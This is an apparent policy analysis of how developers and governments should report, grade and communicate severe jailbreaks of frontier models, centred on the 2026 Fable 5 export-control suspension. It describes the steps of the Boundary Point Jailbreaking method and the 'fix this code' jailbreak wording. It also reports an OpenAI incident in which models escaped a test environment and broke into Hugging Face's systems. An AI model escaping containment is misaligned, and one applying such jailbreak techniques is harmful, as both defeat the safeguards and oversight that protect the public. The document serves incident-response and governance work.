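Senders can state the handling limits with labels from the Traffic Light Protocol, which security teams use to mark how widely information may be shared. The October guidance is marked "TLP:CLEAR", which means anyone may share it. The strictest label, TLP:RED, limits information to the individual recipients, while TLP:AMBER+STRICT lets them share it within their organisation when colleagues need to know. These labels depend on trust and don't override the law. Meserole asked Congress to clarify when the public could obtain sensitive information that companies voluntarily give to agencies.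 Until that is clear, a developer should assume that a journalist might one day read the notice.

California and New York prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that calls a jailbreak harmless before testing it would have more trouble relying on that exception than one that admits what it doesn't know.

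### How early to give notice

Early information is often wrong, but reporting it and amending the report later is better than staying silent. California and New York both let developers amend their reports. The Frontier Model Forum does warn that a short deadline can produce unreliable reports if it is based on the assumption that the developer has already found the cause or measured the impact. An early report may also alarm officials about something that turns out to be trivial. The first notice can be short, as long as it is clearly provisional.

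Every additional recipient also increases the chance of a leak. If each recipient has an independent 1% chance of leaking the details, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten recipients and 40% with 50. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why the prompt should go to few people even if the summary goes to many. A leaked summary may bring the developer bad press, but a leaked prompt could give attackers a working jailbreak before anyone has blocked it.

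Overreaction is harder to prevent, because the sender can't control what officials do with a notice. But waiting doesn't reliably prevent it either. In June, officials would have heard about the jailbreak from Amazon even if Anthropic had stayed silent. If a developer says nothing while it investigates, someone with less technical knowledge or a commercial interest in the outcome may describe the problem first.

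New York's rule is a better model for timing than California's. It requires developers to report once they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if they haven't formally decided that one has. This makes it harder to delay by prolonging the investigation. A similar rule for jailbreaks could require developers to notify CAISSI within 24 hours of having good reason to think that one might be severe. If staff can't reproduce a credible report of a severe jailbreak within three days, they should still send the notice and mark it unconfirmed. Jailbreaks inside the safety margin could go into a monthly summary, unless someone disputes the grade.

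If the technique also works on other developers' models, the developer that received the report should tell them and the government at the same time. It can often check this within hours by trying the prompt on public versions of those models. If it tells only the government, officials may restrict one company's model while several others have the same weakness. Telling only competitors may later lead officials to suspect that the companies were hiding the problem together.

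A developer that sends an early notice is also obliged to correct it. It should record who received the notice and send all of them every update, even if the update is that the jailbreak was harmless or never worked. Recipients who passed the notice on should do the same. Otherwise an official who heard the first alarming summary from a colleague may still rely on it after the engineers have shown it was wrong.

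## How a government should decide what to do

Officials have to decide how to respond to a serious jailbreak before anyone fully understands it. In June 2026 the US government had no set procedure for making that decision. Two weeks after the order against Fable 5, CNAS proposed one, which CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) would run.

### The process CNAS proposes

The two agencies would set up the process in advance and use it for every new jailbreak report. It has six steps:

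1. Staff take in the report.
2. They reproduce the attack and variants of it.
3. They try it on models from across the industry.
4. They grade its severity on the four CNAS axes.
5. They coordinate what other parts of the government learn.
6. They authorise public disclosure in a way that keeps the security risk low.

Officials heard about Amazon's finding on 11 June and issued the order the next day. Nobody outside the government knows how many of the steps they completed in between. The third step would probably have helped most, because the two sides disagreed mainly about whether other models could do the same things.

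CNAS also wants the agencies to meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders are ahead, since this can change quickly. Anthropic's test results in January 2026 suggested that defenders were gaining, but in February the UK AI Security Institute developed a method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. Normally a refusal doesn't show attackers how close they came. The new method adds random distortions to harmful requests until some get through, and uses the share that succeeds as a score. It then gradually removes the distortions while adjusting the attack text to keep the score high, until the attack works on undistorted requests. Officials who had heard about this in February would have been less surprised by a jailbreak in June.

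After grading a jailbreak, the government would choose a response proportionate to the risk. CNAS lists four responses that involve the model: patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more generally, limiting access to people who verify their identity, and cutting off public access. It doesn't specify which response fits which grade, but some matches are fairly obvious. A patch is enough for a narrow jailbreak that gives attackers little help. Identity checks suit a jailbreak that unlocks help defenders also need. Cutting off public access makes sense only for a severe jailbreak that attackers can easily get and the developer can't fix quickly.

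The government can also protect the people an attacker might target. If a jailbreak helps attackers break into hospital software, for example, officials can warn hospitals and help them install security patches. Unlike switching off one model, this protects hospitals even if the attackers use another.

The administration may have been trying to buy time in June. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an Axios report in which an official said Fable 5 had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. That is a reasonable purpose for a suspension. But the order also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders who were using it to find and repair flaws, so it probably slowed the hardening it was supposed to allow.

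### A rule for when to suspend a model

Suppose that suspending a model causes society a loss of C each day, and that a severe jailbreak would add harm H for each day the model stays up. If the probability that the jailbreak is severe is p, leaving the model up causes expected harm of p × H a day. Suspension is worthwhile when this is more than C, that is, when p is greater than C/H.

With invented values of C = 10 and H = 50, the threshold is 10/50, or 20%. Officials should suspend the model if they think there is a 30% chance that the jailbreak is severe, but not if they think the chance is 10%. The threshold changes a lot with the circumstances.

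| Situation | Calculation | Suspend if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 10/50 | 20% |
| Attackers can get half of the harmful help from other models | 10/25 | 40% |
| Attackers can get all of it from other models | H is zero | Never |
| Suspension prevents only 40% of the added harm | 10/(0.4 × 50) | 50% |
| The jailbreak could do ten times as much harm | 10/500 | 2% |

H includes only the harm that the jailbreak adds, so it is smaller when other models give the same help. Suspension may also fail to prevent some of that added harm, for instance because attackers have already saved the code they need or stolen a copy of the model. If other models supply half the help and suspension prevents only 40% of the remaining harm, the threshold is 10/(0.4 × 25), or 100%, so suspension can at best break even.

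In June, Anthropic and the administration disagreed mainly about H. If Anthropic was right that H was close to zero, no value of p (the chance that the administration was right) would justify a suspension.

Testing can be worth far more than a good guess. Suppose that p is 30%, that a severe jailbreak would take 18 days to fix (as long as the June controls lasted), and that one day of testing would show for certain whether the jailbreak was severe. The government has four options:

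| Option | Expected cost over 18 days |
|---|---|
| Leave the model up throughout | 0.3 × 50 × 18 = 270 |
| Suspend it throughout | 10 × 18 = 180 |
| Leave it up during a day of testing, then suspend it only if the jailbreak is severe | (0.3 × 50) + (0.3 × 17 × 10) = 66 |
| Suspend it during a day of testing, then restore it unless the jailbreak is severe | 10 + (0.3 × 17 × 10) = 61 |

Testing reduces the loss from 180 to 61, while keeping the model up or taking it down during the test changes it by only 5. On 12 June, the government and Anthropic argued about whether Fable 5 should stay up that afternoon. With numbers like these, agreeing on a test would have been much more useful.

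This calculation optimistically assumes that a one-day suspension loses only one day's use. Kahn (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Fable model is back* that even a temporary control did permanent damage, because customers learned that they couldn't safely depend on American models for anything essential. Suppose any suspension, however short, causes an additional one-off loss of 30. Suspending before the test then means a certain loss of 40. Waiting means a loss of 80 if the jailbreak is severe (50 in harm, and 30 because the government has to suspend the model anyway) and nothing if it isn't. Suspending before the test is therefore better only if the probability that the jailbreak is severe is above 40/80, or 50%, rather than 20%.

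The rule's main weakness is that nobody can measure H well. For a jailbreak that helps with biological weapons, someone could argue for a value of 10,000. The threshold would then be 0.1%, and almost any rumour would be enough to take a model offline. Officials should therefore also require some minimum evidence, such as a competent tester having seen the jailbreak work, however large the possible harm.

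### Whether to act before there is proof

The case for suspending access first is that a suspension, unlike many attacks, can be undone. Nobody can recover stolen data once criminals have copied it, and working attack code can spread within hours. The law firm Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes a fast, sweeping suspension, with the technical merits settled later, as the conservative choice for officials who think foreigners could get dangerous abilities through a jailbreak.

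The developer also has an interest in delay. It loses money and customers when a model goes offline, and it can nearly always ask for one more test. David Sacks accused Anthropic of putting "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety" (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding had damaged the government's trust. Whether or not these criticisms were fair, a government can't let a company decide when the evidence against its own product is good enough.

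Critics reply that a suspension also harms security, because defenders lose access to the model. The effect may outlast the order. Alex Stamos told Axios that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research", and other experts worried that developers would remove useful abilities to avoid punishment. That would be a serious loss if officials had misjudged the original jailbreak.

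A government can best address the point about defenders by exempting them. Lutnick exempted some users of Mythos 5 on 26 June, after they had been without it for two weeks. Preparing a list of exempt organisations in advance would prevent much of this disruption, but it would do little for small companies and independent researchers, who are unlikely to be on the list.

The charge of unequal treatment is harder to answer. Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, also celebrated the order as proof that the department had been right to throw Anthropic out. The administration's best reply is that it had a specific report about one company's model, and that the company didn't withdraw the model when asked. It also believed that no competitor's model was as capable as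 Mythos. If true, those are legitimate differences. To find out, the government would have had to try Amazon's technique on the competitors' models, as the third step of the CNAS process requires.

The case for acting early is strong when a competent tester has reproduced a jailbreak that gives attackers something new, even if nobody knows how far it extends. The case is much weaker when the only evidence is a summary over the phone. The critics' best point is that a day or less of testing can often confirm such a jailbreak or show that there is nothing to worry about. If an attack is already under way, a government may not have a day and should suspend the model before testing.

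### What export controls can do

The main attraction of export controls in June was speed. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said Anthropic was under controls within two hours of refusing to pull back the model (Stan 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). By the timings from Anthropic's side, the order came nearly three hours after the 90-minute deadline ran out, so the refusal Michael meant must have come after the deadline. Few other powers would have let the government act against a software company on a Friday afternoon.

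The Commerce Department's "is informed" letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world. The department usually uses these letters more narrowly. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, it regularly sends them to makers of computer chips and chip equipment to require licences for dealings with particular parties in China. A public rule often follows.

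The law fits some parts of an AI model better than others. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might try to control:

- **The weights**, the numbers that make up the model. These are the clearest case, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when people use Fable 5, so a control on them would affect some of the company's staff and hardly any of its users.
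- **Particular outputs**, such as code for an attack. The regulations cover information that is necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include some answers. Harvard Law Review points out that the letter didn't mention individual outputs or name any such items.
- **Access to the running model.** This is what the letter restricted, and it has the weakest legal basis.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power. Commerce can argue that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology, because a foreign company can ask a model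 huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. But Harvard Law Review notes that the regulations don't treat merely potential access as a release. They also don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an expert could reverse-engineer its source code.

The lawsuit filed on 23 June came from Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada. Anthropic got its model back when the controls ended a week later, without a court ruling on any of these questions.

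Even if the order was lawful, nationality is a poor way to decide who may use a jailbroken model. An American criminal is as dangerous as a foreign one. The June order kept Americans from using the model only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from everyone else. Greenberg Traurig has since advised companies to work out which of their foreign staff use frontier models, including through automated tools. If developers and their customers get good at identifying foreign users, a similar order would leave the model and its jailbreak available to every American, while shutting out allied governments and foreign defenders.

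The order could also have made the jailbreak harder to fix. Rozenshtein warned that controls might bar some of the researchers needed for the work, since Anthropic employs many foreigners. Mayer Brown notes that the 26 June exemption covered foreign employees' use of Mythos 5 but didn't address Fable 5, the model with the jailbreak. Read literally, the order would also have barred the UK AI Security Institute's testers, who had already spent days attacking Fable 5's safeguards.

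Export controls can't recall a model that anyone can download. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that once the weights are public, controls work only at the right chokepoints. Kahn adds that users can remove the classifiers from these models and that people with the weights can always find a jailbreak. He also reports that more American companies were discussing open models after the shutdown, and that the most capable open models were Chinese. If a suspension drives customers to those models, they end up with weaker safeguards.

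Mayer Brown describes a more precise option. The Commerce Department could identify the technical features that make a model worrying and publish a control under the temporary category its regulations already have for new items. Every developer would then know the threshold. This would take longer than sending a letter, so it can't replace emergency powers, but officials would need those powers less often.

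### Licensing without a licensing law

Many critics argue that the June order created a licensing system, whatever the government called it. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it "a backdoor licensing regime" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*). Dean Ball, who briefly helped the administration shape its AI policy, wrote that the requirements "change constantly and are always a secret", even to the officials who apply them, and that they are harsher for organisations the administration dislikes.

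The administration could answer that no law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. It intervened once, over a specific problem, and lifted the controls in less than three weeks. Its review of new models before release is voluntary.

All of that is true, but companies respond to threats as well as laws. On 26 June another developer limited the launch of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who they were. The company called this a "short-term step", according to Mayer Brown. No licence was involved, but the company had just seen Fable 5 disappear, which gave it a good reason to agree. In October, Michael said export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. The critics are therefore largely right that the most capable American models need the government's approval in practice, even if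 there is no formal application process.

Some of the same critics would accept a proper licensing system. Transformer argues that private companies shouldn't decide alone what risks society bears, but objects to a decision made after release, without formal tests or agreed thresholds. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks for a legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments, with fines tied to a company's global revenue. The power would cover only models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, by developers that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Rozenshtein notes that Dario Amodei had called for such a power days before the order. Anthropic's proposal is not a neutral standard, because the company would help to shape a law that it would be subject to.

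Passing a law wouldn't by itself solve the problem of discretion. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a bill that would require permits from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, whose head would have complete authority to define "advanced" AI and could change the definition over time. Developers would know they needed a permit but still might not know how to qualify for one. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September doesn't solve the problem either, because a voluntary promise can't limit what the government may order.

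### Safeguards for the decision

A government can act quickly and still follow rules, the most important of which is to put the evidence in writing. An order to suspend a model should state what the model did, who reproduced it, which other models they tried and how much harm officials expect. If some of this is secret, the government can give the secret parts to developer staff with security clearances and publish a summary.

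The order should also state its purpose, because that determines when it should end. In June, officials gave several different purposes. Sacks said the controls were meant to get the jailbreak fixed, according to ANI's *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026). The official quoted by Transformer wanted time to harden the government's systems, which could take weeks even if Anthropic fixed the jailbreak in an hour. Michael's remarks suggest that the controls were partly a penalty for not cooperating. A developer can't tell what it has to do unless it knows which purpose applies. Just Security similarly asked Commerce to say publicly what the threat is, what steps would remove it, and whether other models might face the same restrictions.

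The developer needs a real chance to reply. Ninety minutes is enough time to object but not to run a careful comparison with other models. In an emergency, the suspension could start at once, with the developer's reply due within a day. Officials should then have to answer the reply's main technical points in writing, though the developer would have no veto.

An expiry date limits the damage a mistaken order can do. Suppose an emergency order lapses after 72 hours unless testers have reproduced the jailbreak and a senior official renews the order in writing. With C = 10, a mistaken order would cost 30, plus any one-off cost, compared with 180 for one that lasted 18 days. The June order would have been due for renewal on the evening of Monday 15 June, after Anthropic's engineers had met Commerce officials. If tests take longer than three days, as some do, especially in biology, the government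 could renew the order, but it would have to say which tests remained and when it expected the results.

Technical findings should be separate from the political decision. Testers can estimate whether a jailbreak works, how far it extends and whether other models give the same help. Accountable officials should decide how much risk the public should accept and how to weigh a bank's security against a hospital's. The testers should finish and sign their findings, including any disagreements, before officials choose a response. Officials could still overrule the testers, but would have to record why. CNAS similarly says its own process would inform the government's decisions without making them.

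That separation is difficult now because CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order and the NSA had reportedly pressed for export controls. The NSA also breaks into foreign systems, so it might sometimes prefer to keep a useful jailbreak secret. Michael is a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, where he is responsible for relations with AI companies and for how they report incidents. A company that reports a jailbreak through that system therefore reports it to someone who publicly defends export controls as a punishment. At a minimum, CAISI and the NSA should record their findings separately, and neither should have to clear them with the officials who choose the response.

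Courts are too slow to help in the first few days of a suspension, but they matter if it continues. Anthropic's full framework calls for "procedural, judicial, and structural" safeguards against overly broad discretion. One practical safeguard would let the government renew an emergency order once on its own authority and require a judge's approval for any further renewal. The judge would need to decide only whether the government had tested the jailbreak, answered the developer and applied the same standard to comparable models, not whether the jailbreak was dangerous.

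## Telling the public

When Fable 5 went offline on the evening of 12 June 2026, the main explanation available to users came from Anthropic, the company whose safeguards were in dispute. The government had not published its order or its reasons.

Customers mostly needed practical information, such as which services had stopped, what they could use instead and when the model would return. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes Al Carns, a British MP, who said UK hospitals had been piloting the model. Anthropic told customers straight away that its other models would keep working, but nobody could tell them how long the outage would last. A few days later, thezvi quoted prediction markets that put the chance of access returning by 1 July at about 55%.

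Security teams need to know what a jailbreak helps attackers do, which of their own systems to patch first and what signs of misuse to look for. They should hear before the public does, because they can act on the news. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA similarly lists affected parties first, then government, then the public. Most other people only want to know whether they are in danger or need to do anything. The answer is usually no, and the developer should say so.

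### Three statements

A developer can't answer all these questions on the first day. It should plan three statements and keep the content of later ones out of earlier ones.

The developer publishes the first notice within hours. It confirms that someone has made a claim and that staff are checking it, but doesn't yet call the claim true or false. It also tells customers about any change to the service and when to expect the next update.

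The second statement, usually issued some days after the first, reports what the developer found. By then staff should know whether the output was genuine, whether they could reproduce it, and whether weaker models give the same help. The developer should state its confidence in each answer separately and give counts where it can, as in a notice to officials.

The developer publishes the full account after the fix. It covers the timeline, who outside the company tested the fix, how many more harmless requests the new safeguards block, and any errors in the developer's earlier statements.

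Most jailbreak reports don't need a public notice. If a developer announced every one, people would soon stop reading the announcements. A first notice is worth publishing if the claim is already spreading, the service has changed, or people need to protect themselves.

### Safe and unsafe details

| Detail | When to publish it |
|---|---|
| Affected model and version, and any limits on the service | In the first notice |
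| Severity level, with the separate scores behind it | With the finding |
| Number of attempts and successes | With the finding |
| Status of the fix | In every statement, without naming the routes that are still open |
| General type of technique | After the fix, if the description isn't enough to repeat it |
| Exact prompts | Not publicly; testers and other developers get them through a secure channel |
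| Full outputs | Not publicly if they contain dangerous content; a summary is enough |

The general type of technique is the hardest of these to judge, because a description of a simple jailbreak may be enough for someone to use it. On 12 June Anthropic explained that the reported method amounted to giving Fable 5 a particular program's code and asking the model to repair it. Katie Moussouris then published the wording "fix this code" in her post for Luta Security. This did no harm, because Fable 5 was offline and, if Anthropic was right, the technique gave attackers nothing new. If the model had still been running and the jailbreak had been severe, publishing the same wording would have given attackers instructions they could use.

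### When to stay silent, and for how long

A developer can justify staying silent when the claim isn't public, users don't need to do anything, and an announcement would send attackers looking for a technique that the developer can soon block. Embarrassment alone doesn't justify silence. Silence also stops being practical once the developer restricts the model, since customers will notice and guess at the reason. A developer that stays silent in public should still tell officials and other affected companies.

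An embargo should have an end date from the first day. The CERT Coordination Center's 45 days would be a reasonable default. The embargo should end early if the technique leaks or attackers start using it. If another developer needs more time, the parties can extend it, but they should record the reason and set a new date. When the embargo ends, the developer discloses that the jailbreak existed, how severe it was and how long the fix took, but can keep the prompts secret for longer.

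During the embargo, the public has to trust that the developer won't quietly change its account. Cryptographic commitments can help with this. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, over 99% of the software flaws the model had found were still unpatched. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, the company published cryptographic commitments to the details of the flaws and promised to release those details after the flaws were patched.

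A cryptographic commitment lets a developer prove later that it hasn't changed a document, without publishing the document now. The developer runs the document through a function that produces a short code, called a hash, and publishes only the hash. Changing a single letter would produce a different hash, so anyone can check the document against the hash once it is released. A developer could do this with its first severity assessment of a jailbreak. It should put the prompts in a separate file with its own hash, because checking a hash requires the whole file and only trusted testers should see the prompts. It should also add random text to each file. Otherwise someone could guess a prompt as short as "fix this code" and confirm the guess by computing its hash.

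### The June statements compared

| Statement | Main claim | Evidence offered | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 12 June | The jailbreak was narrow and revealed only minor, known flaws | Its own review of a demonstration, and a comparison with other models | The exploit code, and the request that afternoon to withdraw the model |
| David Sacks, 13 June | The jailbreak was serious and Dario Amodei refused to fix it | Conversations with people inside and outside government | Any technical finding |
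| Unnamed officials, mid-June | Anthropic was reckless, and export controls were a last resort | Their accounts of the phone calls | Test results |
| Howard Lutnick, 26 June | Work with Anthropic had made "significant progress" | None | What the risks were and what had changed |
| Howard Lutnick, 30 June | The controls could end after an evaluation of "diversion risks" | The existence of the evaluation | What the evaluation found |
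| Anthropic, 30 June | Weaker models could do the same work, and a new classifier blocks the technique | The names of the models, the blocking rate and a reference to government testing | The number of attempts, the rate of false alarms and the fixes that officials had rejected |

In its first statement, Anthropic told customers what had stopped working, claimed to have "validated" that other models had the same abilities, and warned that the government's standard would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry. It also called the dispute a misunderstanding. These were confident claims to make within hours of receiving an order that didn't explain the government's concern.

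The worst flaw in Anthropic's statement was that it didn't mention the exploit code. Anthropic could have said that the model had also produced code to exploit a vulnerability in one case, and that staff were testing whether weaker models could do the same. The comparison it published on 30 June would then have looked like the result of a test it had already announced. Instead, Anthropic published the comparison alongside an admission about the exploit code. It also promised more details within 24 hours, but its full account came 18 days later.

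That account was still the best of the June statements. Anthropic named the models it had compared, so other people could try to repeat the work, and admitted that the fix would block more harmless requests. It also told users, in a post on X quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, that some routine coding and debugging would fall back to Opus 4.8 in the near term, so programmers could plan for it.

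Officials talked mainly about Anthropic's behaviour. Sacks wrote that its reaction was "very much at odds with their branding and ethos" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Bracy reports that a senior White House official told Politico the government had been "begging them for hours to work with us". An official also told Fox Business that the company had claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was any retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. None of the officials' claims would help a bank decide whether the jailbreak threatened it, even if they were all true. Sacks did at least say that a fix would end the controls.

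Lutnick's statements were calmer but vague. The letter of 26 June, quoted in Fortune (2026), credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and allowed the model's release to "certain trusted partners". On 30 June Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked "to ensure alignment across the U.S. Government". This seems to mean agreement between agencies, but Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, took it to mean that Fable 5 itself was aligned with US interests. DW reports that Lutnick, in a letter seen by Reuters, listed conditions Anthropic had accepted, such as proactively detecting and addressing security risks. These were promises about future conduct, so readers still couldn't tell what had made the model acceptable.

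Rumours spread easily when official statements contain so little. Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to the model. According to thezvi, The Verge later confirmed that this had been confused with an incident some weeks earlier. The government could have settled the matter in a day with one sentence saying whether Chinese access had played any part.

### Screenshots that spread before anyone checks them

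Pliny the Liberator's screenshots appeared on X before Anthropic had examined them, and the company's denial spread more slowly than the claim. On 23 June the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in a short post headlined *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier, 2026) that someone had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks. He didn't mention that Anthropic disputed this.

Schneier may have been right, since the UK AI Security Institute had got Fable 5 to answer questions about offensive hacking within hours of starting its tests. But people who read only the headline couldn't tell which jailbreak it referred to or how much help the model had given. One commenter under the post asked what the news meant, since hardly anyone has Pliny's skill. CNAS handled the uncertainty better three days later, when it wrote that Amazon's jailbreak had "apparently" let researchers extract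 information useful for cyberattacks.

A developer can respond to screenshots of a claimed jailbreak by numbering them and publishing a line on each, such as "an older model wrote this", "Fable 5 wrote this, and the information is in textbooks" or "we are still checking". It shouldn't reproduce the images. This is more effective than declaring that there was no jailbreak, which starts an argument about what counts as one. Anthropic said Fable 5 hadn't written some of Pliny's answers but, in SecurityWeek's account of its reply, didn't identify which ones, so nobody outside the company could check its explanation against the screenshots.

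### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Communications staff may worry that admitting ignorance makes an organisation look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a single figure, while others also saw a numerical range or a statement that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

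The two ways of admitting uncertainty had quite different effects. The table shows the pooled results of the four experiments in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| What readers saw | Change in trust in the number | Change in trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03, indistinguishable from zero |
| A vague sentence about uncertainty | −0.55 | −0.21 |

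The fourth experiment used immigration figures, a subject that divides British opinion. People with negative views of immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but their views didn't change how they reacted to the uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues then ran a test on the live BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Some saw that unemployment was 3.9%, and others saw the same figure with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and in the statisticians didn't measurably fall.

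*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test during the COVID-19 pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a vague sentence about uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the vague sentence reduced trust in the source, by 0.12 points. In a second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, only the vague sentence reduced trust in the number, and neither wording affected trust in the source. Admitting uncertainty did not increase trust in either study.

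These results carry over to jailbreaks only in part. The experiments concerned uncertainty about a figure, which Kerr and colleagues distinguish from doubts about the quality of the evidence behind it. In June the doubts were mostly about the evidence, such as who had run the tests and whether anyone had repeated them. The figures also came from statisticians or scientists who had no product to defend, and no official was publicly contradicting them. A developer can still reasonably give counts and ranges where it has them. Where it doesn't, naming the unfinished test is probably better than writing that "some uncertainty remains", though the experiments didn't test that alternative.

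### Correcting a false alarm

The stronger argument for admitting uncertainty is that the first statement may turn out to be wrong. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022), Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 people in the UK to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. One group read a confident announcement that the vaccine was 60% effective, while the other read that it was between 50% and 70% effective and that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate. Both groups then learned that better research put the figure nearer 40%.

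The two groups trusted the representative equally at first, and both lost trust after the new research. The group that had read the confident announcement lost 0.34 standard deviations more. Admitting uncertainty helped even though the true figure was outside the range in the cautious announcement too.

The news got worse in this experiment, so it didn't test reactions to a false alarm. If a developer warns of a severe jailbreak that turns out to be trivial, people may be relieved, or they may ignore the next warning. The experiment also measured reactions to an imaginary announcement within a single session. It supports stating uncertainty early but doesn't show how many false alarms the public will tolerate.

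Research on the COVID-19 pandemic suggests that explaining a correction matters as well as issuing it. *Informed decisions about public health and social measures* notes that authorities didn't always explain candidly why their advice had changed, and that people sometimes felt the messages were untruthful. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those 265 people, about 61% felt that key information was missing. These are self-reports, so respondents may have been wrong about what made them more sceptical, but their complaint is plausible.

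A correction to a public warning should state what the developer first believed, what it believes now and what evidence led it to change its view. The developer should publish the correction everywhere the warning appeared. It should also keep the old notice online with the correction at the top, because quietly editing the notice would make an honest mistake look like a cover-up.

### Incidents as advertising

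Some critics think AI companies benefit from announcing dangerous incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, complains that OpenAI presented this as evidence of its models' capability, even though OpenAI itself had lowered their safeguards and failed to contain them. "The apology doubles as an advertisement," Klonick writes, noting that OpenAI brought Hugging Face into a programme for using the same models defensively. The historian Lee Vinsel calls this kind of thing "criti-hype", meaning criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps to sell its products.

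Sacks had made a related charge against Anthropic months before the Fable 5 dispute, accusing it of using fear to win regulations that suited it (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

The criticism fits the June statements only partly. On 12 June Anthropic played down what the jailbreak had unlocked, which would do little to advertise the model. But in its 30 June post it wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws "more effectively than any other model", which was relevant background to its safeguards but also promoted the model.

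Concealing incidents would be worse. Hugging Face had detected the attack and published a notice five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. If OpenAI had stayed silent, Hugging Face would only have suspected who was behind it, and other companies would have known less about protecting themselves. Klonick wants mandatory incident reporting and independent audits. Klonick also accepts that OpenAI didn't stage the breach for publicity, and quotes Zvi Mowshowitz making the same point.

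In a notice about an incident, a developer should describe its own failure before the model's abilities, compare those abilities with what other models can do, and leave products out. An outside tester should confirm any claim that a jailbreak unlocked something unprecedented before the developer makes it. A company that exaggerates a danger to impress customers may also frighten a government into switching off its model.

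### A model first notice

The following notice is invented, as are the company and the model.

> **3 March, 14:00 UTC: We are checking a reported jailbreak of Heron 3**
>
> This morning someone posted nine screenshots that appear to show Heron 3 helping with computer attacks. We don't yet know whether the technique works reliably or gives attackers anything new.
>
> We have compared four of the screenshots with our records. Heron 3 wrote two of the answers, and an older model wrote the other two. A security specialist is reading all four.
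>
> Heron 3 is still available, but we have temporarily turned off its ability to run code, so some programming tasks will fail. Our other models are working normally. You don't need to change your password or take any other action.
>
> We have sent our initial findings to government testers and to other developers whose models may be affected. Please don't repost the prompts. If you know more about the technique, use the jailbreak form on our security page.
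>
> We will post an update here by 20:00 UTC today, even if we have nothing new to report. If any of this turns out to be wrong, we will correct it on this page and explain what changed.
>
> Northfield AI incident team

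## False and inflated claims as a means of swaying policy

The Fable 5 order quickly followed Amazon's report, and anyone who wanted to damage an AI developer, or to push a government towards or away from regulation, could learn from that. There is still no proven public case of a fabricated jailbreak claim changing a government's policy. The Fable 5 order is not one, because Amazon's finding was real and the dispute was about its severity. The best evidence about the risk comes from false claims of election hacking, covert campaigns about AI, and security reports by people who stood to profit from them.

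### Four kinds of claim

Suppose someone posts on X that Heron 3, the imaginary model in the notice above, wrote code that can break into a bank. Any of these could be behind the post:

- **Fabrication.** The person wrote the code and forged the screenshot.
- **Exaggeration.** Heron 3 did write the code, but it only exploits a flaw that free hacking tools already exploit.
- **Timing.** The jailbreak is real and serious, but the reporter kept quiet for three weeks in order to publish it the day before a vote on an AI bill.
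- **Honest mistake.** The reporter believes Heron 3 wrote the code, but a classifier had passed the request to an older model.

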